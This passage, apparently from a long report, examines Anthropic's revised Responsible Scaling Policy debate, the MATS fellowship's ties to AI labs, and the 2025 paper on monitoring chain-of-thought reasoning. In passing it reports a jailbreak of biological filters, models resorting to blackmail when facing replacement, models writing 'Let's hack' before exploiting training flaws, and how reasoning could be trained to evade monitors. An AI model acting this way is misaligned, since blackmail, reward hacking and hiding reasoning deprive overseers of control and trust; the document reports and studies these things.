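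Aysja, a LessWrong commenter, thought the admission about pressure counted against Anthropic. She argued that a company's ability to govern itself is in doubt if it is tempted to understate risks when the truth would hurt it, and that Anthropic had responded by weakening its commitments. She also argued that nobody can act safely without being able to measure the risk, so the grey zone called for more caution. She quoted a line from the first RSP in which Anthropic had rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could excuse its own. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and that a flexible policy is not necessarily more reckless. His reply leaves much of her objection unanswered, because a finding of high risk could still alarm customers and regulators even if it no longer triggered a pause.

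Another commenter compared the old promise to nuclear deterrence. Such a promise is meant to change what rivals do beforehand, so it can be worth making even if keeping it would be unpleasant once deterrence has failed. This is a good reply to anyone who assesses a pause only at the moment it would begin. But the promise has to be credible and rivals have to mind Anthropic pausing, and Karnofsky thought at least some of them would have been delighted.

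### Whose disapproval the policy relies on

Without the threat of a pause, Anthropic's staff need another reason to meet the Roadmap's goals. Karnofsky thought the risk of embarrassment would provide one. He did not think the old policy had ever made people put safeguards above everything else. In his view, it had worked because everyone at Anthropic knew that the leadership had publicly adopted a goal, so anyone who got in the way met resistance. He expected the same now because a failure would embarrass the company, and he predicted that "leadership will be annoyed and performance reviews will reflect this".

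Annoyed managers and performance reviews put pressure on employees only as long as the employer wants the goal met. Embarrassment affects the company only if people notice that it has fallen short. Karnofsky mentioned two groups who might: outside observers, who can compare companies' reports, and employees who sincerely care about the policy. He conceded that nothing in the RSP forces the reports to be good. Few people can tell a careful Risk Report from a perfunctory one, and many of those who can belong to the AI safety community. If he is right about how the policy works, it depends partly on Anthropic's staff caring what that community thinks.

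Yet he was also frustrated that people had treated the RSP as a "sacred cow" and considered any loosening dishonourable, and he wanted them to judge changes on their merits. Mowshowitz replied that people's anger about broken commitments had been the enforcement mechanism. He has a point, because a company has little reason to push itself to meet a goal it can comfortably revise. Anthropic partly addresses this by saying that it will "strive to avoid" weakening its goals merely because it failed to meet them.

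There is some evidence that public goals help. Karnofsky had often heard colleagues object to a change in the safeguards because they would have to explain it in the next public report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also record a goal the company set in February 2026, which was to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of managing this by January 2027 and reported success in October 2026. But Anthropic both chose the goal and graded the result, and it might have done the work without a public goal.

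Outsiders can check some of these claims themselves, because anyone can attack a public chatbot. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the claimed success against jailbreaks and estimated that about ten hours of effort would jailbreak any model. Another commenter pointed out that the demonstration he cited involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had said its ASL-3 protections did not cover. One of the researchers behind the demonstration confirmed this, but added that they had later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work, and that the vulnerability had since been fixed. Habryka said he might be wrong. Outsiders can't test Anthropic's internal security in the same way, so any embarrassment over it depends on what employees know. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them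 to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to the rest.

### What employees had said about the promise

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Habryka complained that employees had actively encouraged that impression. He wrote that they had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast. When he pressed them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, they replied that any such promise had been vague, whereas the RSP was explicit and he should hold the company to it.

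Employees also told Habryka at events that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not. He thought this was absurd and predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. By his account, nearly everyone he spoke to dismissed him, and some told him to defer to people with more security experience. Karnofsky now agreed that the target had been out of reach. Habryka did not include Karnofsky in his complaint because he had found Karnofsky's own statements consistent over the years.

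These are one man's memories of private conversations, mostly with people he does not name, and he was already a critic of the company. But there is a public record of one exchange from 2023, in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear, that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy, and that this was an "exceedingly lazy" take. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a colleague, marked his agreement.

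Hubinger defended himself in 2026 by saying he had been answering a claim about what was in the policy. He said it did contain clear conditions, and that whether Anthropic might later change them was a separate question. He added that he had always said RSPs would work only if they led to regulation, and since that had become very unlikely, people should now expect less of them. Habryka replied that if the company can change its promise at any time, nobody can know from it when the company will actually pause. If LessWrong assured a worried user that its privacy policy forbade sharing private messages, then changed the policy a week later and shared them, the user would not be satisfied to hear that the assurance had only described the old text.

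Hubinger's reading of his own words is possible, and Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agreed that Habryka had picked a poor example. But most readers in 2023 would surely have thought that the company had bound itself. Hubinger probably thought so too. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a betting market on the question. Habryka says its terms had no exception for a change of policy. Given his prediction, Hubinger is more likely to have been overconfident than to have been misleading anyone.

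Thomas's account is the best corroboration because he counted himself among those who had acted badly. He wrote that Anthropic's first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3 reflects, and he thought this showed poor judgment.

The pause promise originated both outside and inside Anthropic. Karnofsky and METR developed the general idea outside the company, with an escape clause. Anthropic then wrote a stricter version, and its employees vouched for it. In February 2026, the critics wanted Anthropic to admit that it had broken a promise and to stop describing its intentions as commitments. That standard came from outside the company, and they kept applying it after Anthropic changed its position. They mostly did not ask Anthropic to keep the promise itself. Habryka called the old RSP unworkable and thought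 the company was right to abandon it, and Mowshowitz knew of almost nobody who wanted a senseless pause just because Anthropic had once promised one.

### Who had relied on it

Aysja wrote that many people had relied on the promise, including when "making career decisions". Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had acted on it. He had mostly seen the quotation from Hubinger. He had never encountered such a promise first-hand, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

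He was right on the narrow point, since nobody in the thread described taking or turning down a job because of the RSP. The closest to confirmation was an exchange on X, where Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, asked whether Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety. Thomas replied that the RSP "definitely played some role", although talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalled that in 2022 Anthropic employees justified their jobs to him by saying that the company would not push the frontier. He said that when that assurance lapsed, the RSP became the argument for Anthropic's safety.

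Habryka made a much larger claim, that about 60% of the community's talent and money had gone into plans built on conditional promises, including both measuring when a model becomes dangerous and writing policies about what to do next. Karnofsky disagreed, pointing out that work on measuring dangerous capabilities had started earlier and was useful for other reasons. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated some of his ratios, and guessed that the RSP accounted for 15 to 20% of the safety-related work at Anthropic. So people probably did rely on the promise, but nobody has shown how many or how heavily.

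### What employees said in public

The test of conflict is whether any employee applied the community's standard against Anthropic's wishes. In the LessWrong thread and the reactions that Mowshowitz collected, no employee opposed dropping the pause promise. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher, defended the change on X and said that the company had misjudged how favourable the politics would be by then. Karnofsky put more weight on flaws in the original design and said that the political disappointment was not new.

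Thomas again came closest to dissent. He felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first RSP, and he said he had three significant complaints about the new one, which he challenged readers to find for themselves. But he thought version 3 was a substantial improvement. He took a fairly safe position, accepting the community's criticism of how employees had talked in the past while supporting his employer's latest decision.

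There was more disagreement inside the company. Karnofsky mentioned a lot of internal discussion about whether the Roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the old commitments. Thomas said that staff could see early discussion of the change from January 2025, and that drafts had circulated more widely for at least three months. Anyone who objected had time to say so privately or to leave.

Non-disparagement agreements like OpenAI's probably don't explain the employees' public silence, because Anthropic promises not to let such agreements block safety criticism. Many employees may have found Karnofsky persuasive. Their shares in the company gave them another reason to avoid a public quarrel. Selection could also explain the silence, if people who wanted strict rules had never joined Anthropic.

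One commenter, who appeared to work at Anthropic, wrote that "easily a dozen people" would resign and blow the whistle if the company hid serious evidence of danger to avoid regulation. That may be true, but it was another assurance about the future from inside Anthropic, and readers had just seen the company drop its pause commitment.

### Money and the manners of the forum

One commenter was astonished that people could write "walls of text" about the policy without mentioning an obvious conflict of interest, and blamed LessWrong's culture of criticising the argument and not the person. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stood to become a billionaire when the company went public, and so did Karnofsky through his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei.

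The thread mostly supports this. Karnofsky described his job at Anthropic in the post but did not mention his marriage or any financial stake. Apart from the complaint, only one comment discussed personal wealth. The commenter suggested that Amodei might be softening his public statements to help the company's share sale, because he and others had pledged to give away most of their money. The commenter also acknowledged that anyone who held shares should worry about bias in such reasoning. Nobody replied to the complaint, and Karnofsky did not address it.

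It is less clear that good manners were the cause. Commenters were willing to question people's motives. One listed the possibilities that Anthropic's safety efforts were elaborate public relations, or that Amodei was badly biased. Several discussed the company's commercial incentives. Many regular readers probably also knew about Karnofsky's marriage and thought it needed no repeating. On the other hand, Habryka wrote on X that the senior employees who had vouched for the RSP were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars, but left this out of his long comments on LessWrong. Perhaps he thought the forum called for a different kind of argument.

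This matters for the test of dependence. The community could evidently criticise Anthropic harshly, both on its own main forum and directly to the responsible employee. But a norm against discussing authors' finances makes it harder for newcomers to weigh what they read. Karnofsky's post made the kind of detailed, reasonable case where a reader would want to know about the author's finances. In the post, he raised the same worry about other people, writing that impartial outside reviewers could be hard to find because so many Anthropic employees had friends in the community and might donate to it.

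### What the criticism changed

Karnofsky had shown people the new policy before its release and received private feedback. He reported many questions about how different audiences would understand the announcement, but did not say who asked them or attribute any change in the policy to them. The published version did not include the promise to pause, so any private objections to dropping it were unsuccessful.

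Readers had a small effect on the policy. Anthropic released version 3.1 on 2 April 2026 and said that readers had noted two unclear passages. The new version stated explicitly that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which had already been true under version 3 and did not restore the promise to pause. It also clarified the threshold for automated research, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI development. Version 3 defined this as compressing two years of progress into one, and readers had asked whether doubling researchers' productivity would count. Anthropic said it would not, because the progress itself has to double. If models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve $9^2 = 81$-fold in a year. In July the company made the threshold harder still to reach by adding that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even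 if AI was all that kept it from slowing further.

Version 3.2, also in April, came closer to what critics wanted. It allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, to request outside review of a Risk Report, and required that the reviewers have the Trust's approval. Williams and Freund had objected that review was compulsory only under narrow conditions, and Karnofsky himself had thought those conditions somewhat too strict. Anthropic did not say that outside criticism had prompted the change.

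The critics had less success in stopping the use of the word "commitment". When Thomas used it on X to describe version 3, Habryka asked him not to start using it again so soon and proposed "intending". Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", but Mowshowitz rejected that too. Anthropic still wrote "We commit to the following governance measures" in the version that took effect in July, which it listed as current in December.

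I.M.J. McInnis, another commenter, had wanted Amodei to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation. By then nine eventful months had passed, so the thread deserves little credit for the proposal.

The community improved some wording and possibly the rules on outside review, and it somewhat reduced trust in Anthropic. Mowshowitz wrote that he would no longer treat anything the company said about its future conduct as binding, though he thanked it for dropping the promise openly and in advance. He promised to admit his mistake publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant sacrifice.

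The old commitment would have been tested within the year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected. The day before, it had said that its newest released model had probably not crossed the threshold. The threshold closely resembles the highest one for AI research in the old RSP. As Karnofsky understood that policy, Anthropic would then have had to either have security against state-backed hackers or pause. Under version 3, it has to pursue its Roadmap goals and, if it heavily redacts a Risk Report on models that cross the threshold, submit the report to outside review.

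Karnofsky could say that, as he predicted, Anthropic found it easier to admit crossing the line once the admission no longer required it to stop. The admission may still have been late, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already passed an early-warning threshold. Aysja could reply that the original policy would have mattered most at this point, but Anthropic had removed the pause commitment nine months earlier.

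## The MATS fellowship and the route into the labs

Many people join the MATS fellowship (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) before they have ever worked at a lab. They might learn there what to expect of an AI company before they work for one. But many of their mentors work for labs, including Sam Bowman, who defended Anthropic's new policy on X, and Neel Nanda, the only serving lab employee to sign the Right to Warn letter by name. Fellows might therefore learn what labs look for in a recruit instead.

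### How MATS works

In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years. By June 2026, it reported over 500 fellows in an advertisement on the mailing list DMANET (2026). Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, and can then apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months. About 80% of recent applicants for this extension received it, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. MATS offers the cohort starting in January 2027 a stipend of $6,400 a month, up to $16,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel.

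About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers. In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS (2026) described three stages. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the remaining applications, mainly on research and technical skill. Finally, applicants chose "streams", each made up of one or more mentors with a research agenda, and the mentors made the final decision by ranking their applicants. A reference from an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind.

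MATS requires more than skill. It tells applicants to its largest track, which covers experimental work on AI models, that "mission alignment" is highly important. Applicants should be able to explain why their research would reduce the risks of advanced AI, not only why it would make a good paper.

MATS chooses its mentors through what it calls a "chain of trust". Staff pick advisers, advisers rate the people who want to mentor, mentors pick fellows, and fellows often pick their projects. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to take 80. The twelve advisers who rated the applicants included members of labs' safety teams and people from nonprofits, think tanks and grantmakers. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and it took some people rated between 5 and 7, partly to offset any bias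 among the advisers.

At first MATS kept its advisers' names private so that the advisers could speak frankly without fear of reprisals. A LessWrong commenter objected that outsiders could not check a chain of trust without knowing who was in it, and that "having worked at a scaling lab" was weak evidence about a person's judgment. MATS later named some of the advisers.

The labs provide very little of MATS's funding. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists donations totaling about $20.9 million in cash for 2025. About 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's original donors. The labs gave credits for using their models, worth $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026. Their larger contribution is their employees' time, which these accounts do not include.

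### The mentors and what they teach

MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, published in summer 2025, listed 46 confirmed mentors for the winter 2026 cohort. The list did not give their employers, but most were well-known researchers with public affiliations.

| Employer in mid-2025 | Mentors (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| Anthropic | 9 |
| OpenAI | 2 |
| Nonprofits, universities, smaller companies and others | 24 |

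The count could be off by two or three, because some mentors were changing jobs and others held two jobs. MATS lists Roger Grosse, for example, under Anthropic and also as an associate professor. Even so, the labs employed nearly half of the mentors. The rest included the heads of Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study how AI systems might deceive or evade the people supervising them.

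Lab mentors have the most control in the stream run by Anthropic staff. MATS's *Anthropic* page lists 11 mentors, all Anthropic employees. They pitch projects at the start of the program, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, has the main say on key milestones, and is the first person fellows go to for feedback and advice. In summer 2026 researchers from Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations had also pitched projects at the pitch session, though Anthropic ran it.

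Mentors outside the labs can be just as directive. On MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks say they will set the project's direction, while a biosecurity mentor gives fellows a lot of freedom to choose their own.

Mentors also rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. These ratings largely rise and fall together, probably because mentors form one overall impression of each fellow. That impression can later affect a fellow's job search. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the program had helped their careers, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

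Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, thinks training a researcher often takes an apprenticeship, because experienced people know things that are hard to write down. He calls this "illegible knowledge transfer". Alumni describe it in similar terms. One told MATS in 2024 that the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Another called it osmosis, and mentioned seminars, other fellows and conversations at parties.

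However, in the same survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. One described having friends at several organisations who now pass on information. Another felt much more "in the alignment world" than they would otherwise have been, and expected this to influence big life decisions. These friendships can outlast the program, and a former fellow who takes a job at a lab will have friends elsewhere who notice what that lab does.

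### Where the alumni go

The 2024 survey covered the first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. MATS received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships working on AI alignment or control, and 29% did alignment research independently. MATS combines these figures to report that 78% were in alignment work.

A response rate of 46% leaves a lot of room for error. If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in total, and 85 did not reply. About 56 of the 72 respondents were in alignment work. If none of the other 85 were, the true share was 36%, and if all of them were, it was 90%:

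$$\frac{56}{157}\approx 0.36 \qquad\qquad \frac{56+85}{157}\approx 0.90$$

The 78% figure is probably too high for these cohorts, because alumni who had left the field had less reason to answer. If half of the people who did not reply were in alignment work, the share would be 63%, still a clear majority.

The survey is even less informative about how many alumni help labs make their models more capable. One respondent, or 1.4%, was working on AI capabilities. If one in ten of the 85 other alumni were too, the true figure would be about 6%. MATS originally reported 7%, or five people. It then removed two of the five who had not completed one of the four programs and two who had answered after the cutoff.

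MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. It warned that the respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. Its table of results, which covers 106 of them, seems to show that 50% to 100% of each cohort worked at a frontier lab, or about 81% overall, but the frontier lab column is probably a coding error. The table also has 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the accompanying text gives a range of 50% to "80%+". All 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 are listed at frontier labs, but that cohort appears to be the extension for fellows who had finished the main program that summer, so most of them should still have been at MATS.

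For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs, including 218 from MATS. He estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. MATS gives the same percentage for its alumni who graduated before 2025. But Clay's method missed anyone who did not mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. He also had no formal definition of AI safety work and said he had been "eyeballing it a bit".

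A commenter on Clay's post asked how many fellows worked for the companies "creating the risks", and in which roles. Clay estimated about 30 people, or 4.5%, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. If all 30 had been MATS fellows, they would make up 14% of the MATS profiles, so 14% is a rough upper limit for that sample.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many MATS alumni work on the labs' safety teams. When a reader of the 2024 survey asked what share worked at labs in any role, MATS replied that it was working out where each alumnus had gone and would report this separately. In autumn 2025, MATS announced that more than 200 alumni worked at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but that total also covers the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, METR and others, so it does not show how many went to labs.

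Most of the 36 fellows who stayed for a four-month extension in 2024 hoped to join a frontier lab. About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 and found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a lab and had done so. One had taken a non-safety technical job at a lab, and three were unemployed.

Some fellows who get jobs at the labs return as mentors. According to TurnTrout, the website of the researcher Alex Turner, Alex Cloud went from Turner's mentee to his co-mentor within one round, and then got a job at Anthropic. Cloud was on the mentor list for winter 2026. Sara Price, who in 2024 praised the extension for giving fellows more time to explore independently, appears to be the Sara Price who now leads alignment training at Anthropic and mentors in its stream.

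### The argument over lab jobs

LessWrong users argued about fellows' interest in lab jobs in 2024, in the comments on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. One commenter noted that the field had come to see policy and technical governance as more important. The commenter suggested that MATS was adapting too slowly, and that this might produce a culture and a cohort that "disproportionately wants to join scaling labs".

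Nanda replied that he was obviously biased as a Google DeepMind employee, but that the preference seemed reasonable to him if fellows wanted to join safety teams. He agreed it would be bad if they wanted to work on capabilities. He argued that whoever builds the most powerful AI needs excellent safety researchers, and that some research requires direct access to the best models. He also thought labs were better places to learn engineering. In that cohort, 44% of fellows had worked on interpretability, and the labs had some of the best teams in that field. Redwood did good work on AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their overseers), but as far as he knew it was not hiring. He was also sceptical of inexperienced researchers founding their own organisations.

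The critic answered that MATS chooses both the mentors and the fellows, so it has a lot of influence over fellows' interests. On this view, fellows want to work at labs partly because MATS has favoured the kind of research that labs do.

Nanda and the critic could both be right. A fellow who has spent three months on interpretability may be wise to look for a job at a lab, but might have looked elsewhere after three months on governance. They were mainly arguing about where fellows could do the most good, but the preference for lab jobs has another drawback. Anyone who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to criticise it, including the many who never get an offer. MATS has since broadened its program. The autumn 2026 cohort had seven tracks, including policy and governance, biosecurity, and a new one for people who want to found organisations.

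### Fellowships run by the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI now run fellowships of their own.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Mentors | About half from labs | Anthropic researchers | OpenAI staff |
| Length | 10 to 12 weeks, plus an optional extension | 4 months, with a possible extension | Nearly 5 months |
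| Stipend | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals (2027) | $3,850 a week (2026) | A monthly sum |
| Expected output | Papers, tools or reports | A public output, such as a paper | A paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Jobs at the company | Not applicable | Over 35% of past fellows joined | None promised |

Anthropic's fellowship pays about $16,700 a month, roughly 2.6 times the MATS stipend, although MATS also covers living costs. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic openly uses the program to recruit. In its advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it sought people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". It guaranteed nobody a job, but over 40% of previous fellows had received an offer. Later in the year, Anthropic reported that over 35% of past fellows had joined the company full time to work on safety, and that it had helped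 many others do safety work elsewhere.

OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship on 6 April as a pilot for independent safety research, and the first fellows started in September. The announcement did not mention jobs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the company posted the announcement on social media hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. These outside fellows have less power over the company's decisions than the staff on those teams had, because they leave after five months and cannot use its internal systems.

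Both companies want fellows to publish, and neither announcement mentions a right to block a paper. Confidentiality should rarely be an obstacle, since OpenAI's fellows have no internal access and Anthropic's mainly use open models and public services. Anthropic has also allowed fellows to publish unwelcome results. In one project, fellows put 16 models into simulated companies and found that models from several labs, including Anthropic, sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

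Anthropic has more influence over which questions fellows ask. It requires projects to fit its research priorities, and its mentors pitch the ideas. Some of the results help the company directly. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks based on a few examples, and the method became a key part of the safeguards Anthropic introduced under ASL-3.

For someone who wants to work with Anthropic's researchers, MATS and the company's own fellowship are more alike than their funding suggests. Nine of the 11 mentors in the Anthropic stream at MATS are also listed as potential mentors in the company's January 2026 advertisement. Fellows on competing companies' programs may also work in the same building, because Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, provides workspace for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows.

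### Outside standards or a lab's taste

MATS clearly teaches fellows standards for research: which experiments are worth running, what would count as evidence that a model is deceptive, and how to explain why a result matters for safety. Many fellows start with very little experience. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* reports that five of the eight fellows who worked with Nanda in one 2025 cohort had minimal experience in his branch of interpretability. They presumably learned much of their judgment about what makes good research in that field from him.

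The disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic, though, were about a different kind of standard, such as whether a company may silence former staff or drop a promise to pause. The published alumni results don't cover what fellows think a lab owes the public, or whether MATS changed their minds about it. A fellow could learn to critique other people's experiments very well and still have no settled view on what their employer should disclose.

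If fellows do pick up such views, they hear them from mentors who disagree with one another. Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter while working at Google DeepMind, and Bowman defended Anthropic when it dropped the pause commitment. A mentor's employer is a poor guide to what they will teach about company conduct. Many lab mentors also belonged to the safety community before they joined a lab, so what looks like the lab's taste may have come from the community.

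The idea that MATS trains people to share a lab's taste is more convincing for fellows in the Anthropic stream. Anthropic employees choose them, suggest their projects, judge their progress and write their references, and some of these fellows hope to work at the company. Merton and Kitt described this situation, in which people adopt the norms of a group they want to join. Adopting a lab's norms also affects research outside the labs, because fellows who don't get a lab job may keep doing the kind of work they thought would get them one.

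Some evidence suggests that MATS doesn't simply reproduce its mentors' interests. For winter 2024–25, it accepted a smaller share of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor than of the applicants who worked on evaluations or on oversight and control. One would expect the opposite if the program were still encouraging the enthusiasm for interpretability that Dan Hendrycks blamed on Anthropic. But lab staff were among the advisers, and the labs' own priorities may have been shifting in the same direction.

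Selection weakens both readings. Kidd says that MATS emphasises "acceleration over conversion", meaning that it focuses more on speeding up people already heading for AI safety than on persuading others to enter it. MATS asks applicants about their motivation, gives weight to references from safety organisations, and lets mentors choose whom to train. In Clay's data, 15% of the MATS fellows had already done another of these fellowships. Many fellows probably already hold the community's standards when they arrive, and those who share a lab mentor's taste may have had it when the mentor picked them.

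MATS could investigate this with records it already has. In summer 2026 it made offers to about 120 applicants and put about 63 lower-ranked ones on a waiting list. Applications are a poor guide to who will do well. In three earlier cohorts they explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, so many people on the waiting list were probably about as promising as those who got in. Comparing the two groups a few years later would therefore come fairly close to the housing lottery that the Siegels used. If both groups expected the same things of AI companies, the fellowship probably had not taught fellows those expectations.

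To separate the community's influence from the labs', MATS would also have to compare fellows who wanted and got a lab mentor with those who wanted one but ended up elsewhere. There should be enough fellows in the second group, because only 40 of the 108 people who accepted a place that summer went to their first-choice stream, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*.

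## Workshops and joint papers: the 2025 statement on monitoring AI reasoning

Fellowships give young researchers co-authors at several organisations. Senior researchers at rival labs meet at workshops and in shared offices, and sometimes write together. In July 2025, 41 researchers published a paper asking AI companies to try to keep their models' written reasoning readable. More than half of them worked for competing labs. Those labs' actions since then give some idea of whether such a statement can influence an employer.

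### Where researchers from rival labs meet

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that Adam Gleave founded, runs alignment workshops, often just before a big machine learning conference, when many researchers are already in town. Lab staff attend along with academics, people from nonprofits and some government officials. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Stuart Russell leads, holds a more academic conference. It met in Paris in 2025 and again in 2026, and it tries to bring safety researchers together with people who study present-day harms such as biased algorithms. Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that houses Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows, is a shared office where people from different organisations can see each other every day, all year. That makes it harder for a lab employee to avoid an awkward question there than at a two-day workshop.

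Philanthropy pays for much of this. Coefficient Giving has funded both FAR.AI and Constellation, and Transformer estimated that Coefficient Giving spent more than $205 million on groups working on transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025. The labs don't own these venues, but they decide what their employees may talk about there. A workshop on the most advanced models would be much less useful without lab staff, so organisers have some reason not to embarrass them.

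Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) don't credit a particular event with starting *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, so it is unclear whether the paper grew out of any of these meetings. They published it four months after OpenAI researchers released one of the main studies it draws on. That is very fast for 41 people at about fifteen organisations, which suggests that many of them already knew each other well enough to settle things by message. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that working with people he already knows is "just so much easier". The workshops may have mattered mostly because they helped people get to know each other.

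Meetings helped spread the idea afterwards. Korbak (2025) presented the argument to other researchers in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk that FAR.AI published that November. By July 2026 the subject had its own workshop.

### What the paper asked for

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, in which they plan, calculate and check their work. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag signs of trouble. Models that were about to exploit a flaw in their training have written things like "Let's hack". Korbak and his co-authors gave two reasons why monitoring can work. Models may tend to think out loud, and they may need to do so on hard enough tasks.

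The second reason comes from the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers, from earlier to later. A result that the model reaches in a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input for the next one. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the written text at some point. People can usually follow that text because models first learn language from human writing.

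Training also helps because labs mostly reward correct final answers, whatever reasoning led to them, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. If a company penalised suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

Korbak and his co-authors described this situation as fragile. With much more of the same training, models could drift away from readable English. Companies might grade the reasoning directly, perhaps to make it shorter or less offensive. Even grading only the final answers on how good they look could affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. New architectures could let models reason in internal numbers without writing anything.

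"Chain of Thought Monitorability" recommends that developers build tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour, and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It also recommends considering the scores when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. If reasoning became less readable during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model.

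The 2025 statement accepted that a company might reasonably grade a model's reasoning if doing so made the model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. It took no position on whether companies should show users the full reasoning. Showing it would let users report problems, but would also tempt companies to train the reasoning to "look safe".

### Who signed it

The author list covers most of the leading Western labs.

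| Employer in July 2025 | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| OpenAI | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta | 1 |
| Amazon, Magic and Scale AI | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 |
| Nonprofits and universities | 9 |

The first four rows total 23 people, or 56% of the authors. Nobody from xAI or a Chinese lab signed. Four experts also endorsed the paper: Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who by then had left OpenAI for newer companies. One LessWrong reader noticed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, was missing, and understood that the authors had not invited it.

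Some of the authors had been on opposite sides of earlier disputes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI fifteen months earlier because he no longer trusted it, was a coauthor alongside six OpenAI employees, including Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who led the company's research. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, was also an author. The paper gave only the authors' individual views, but Chen, Pachocki and Legg had influence over how their companies trained models. Their names probably helped colleagues who wanted to raise the subject at work. Their participation also suggests that in July 2025 the labs did not expect the recommendations to be burdensome.

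The evidence is mixed on whether this standard originated outside the companies. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the senior authors, recalled on LessWrong that many people at OpenAI had long wanted to avoid putting training pressure on the chain of thought for safety reasons. So at least one lab's staff held a version of the standard well before the joint paper. Government and nonprofit researchers helped make it a standard that people at several companies could hold one another to.

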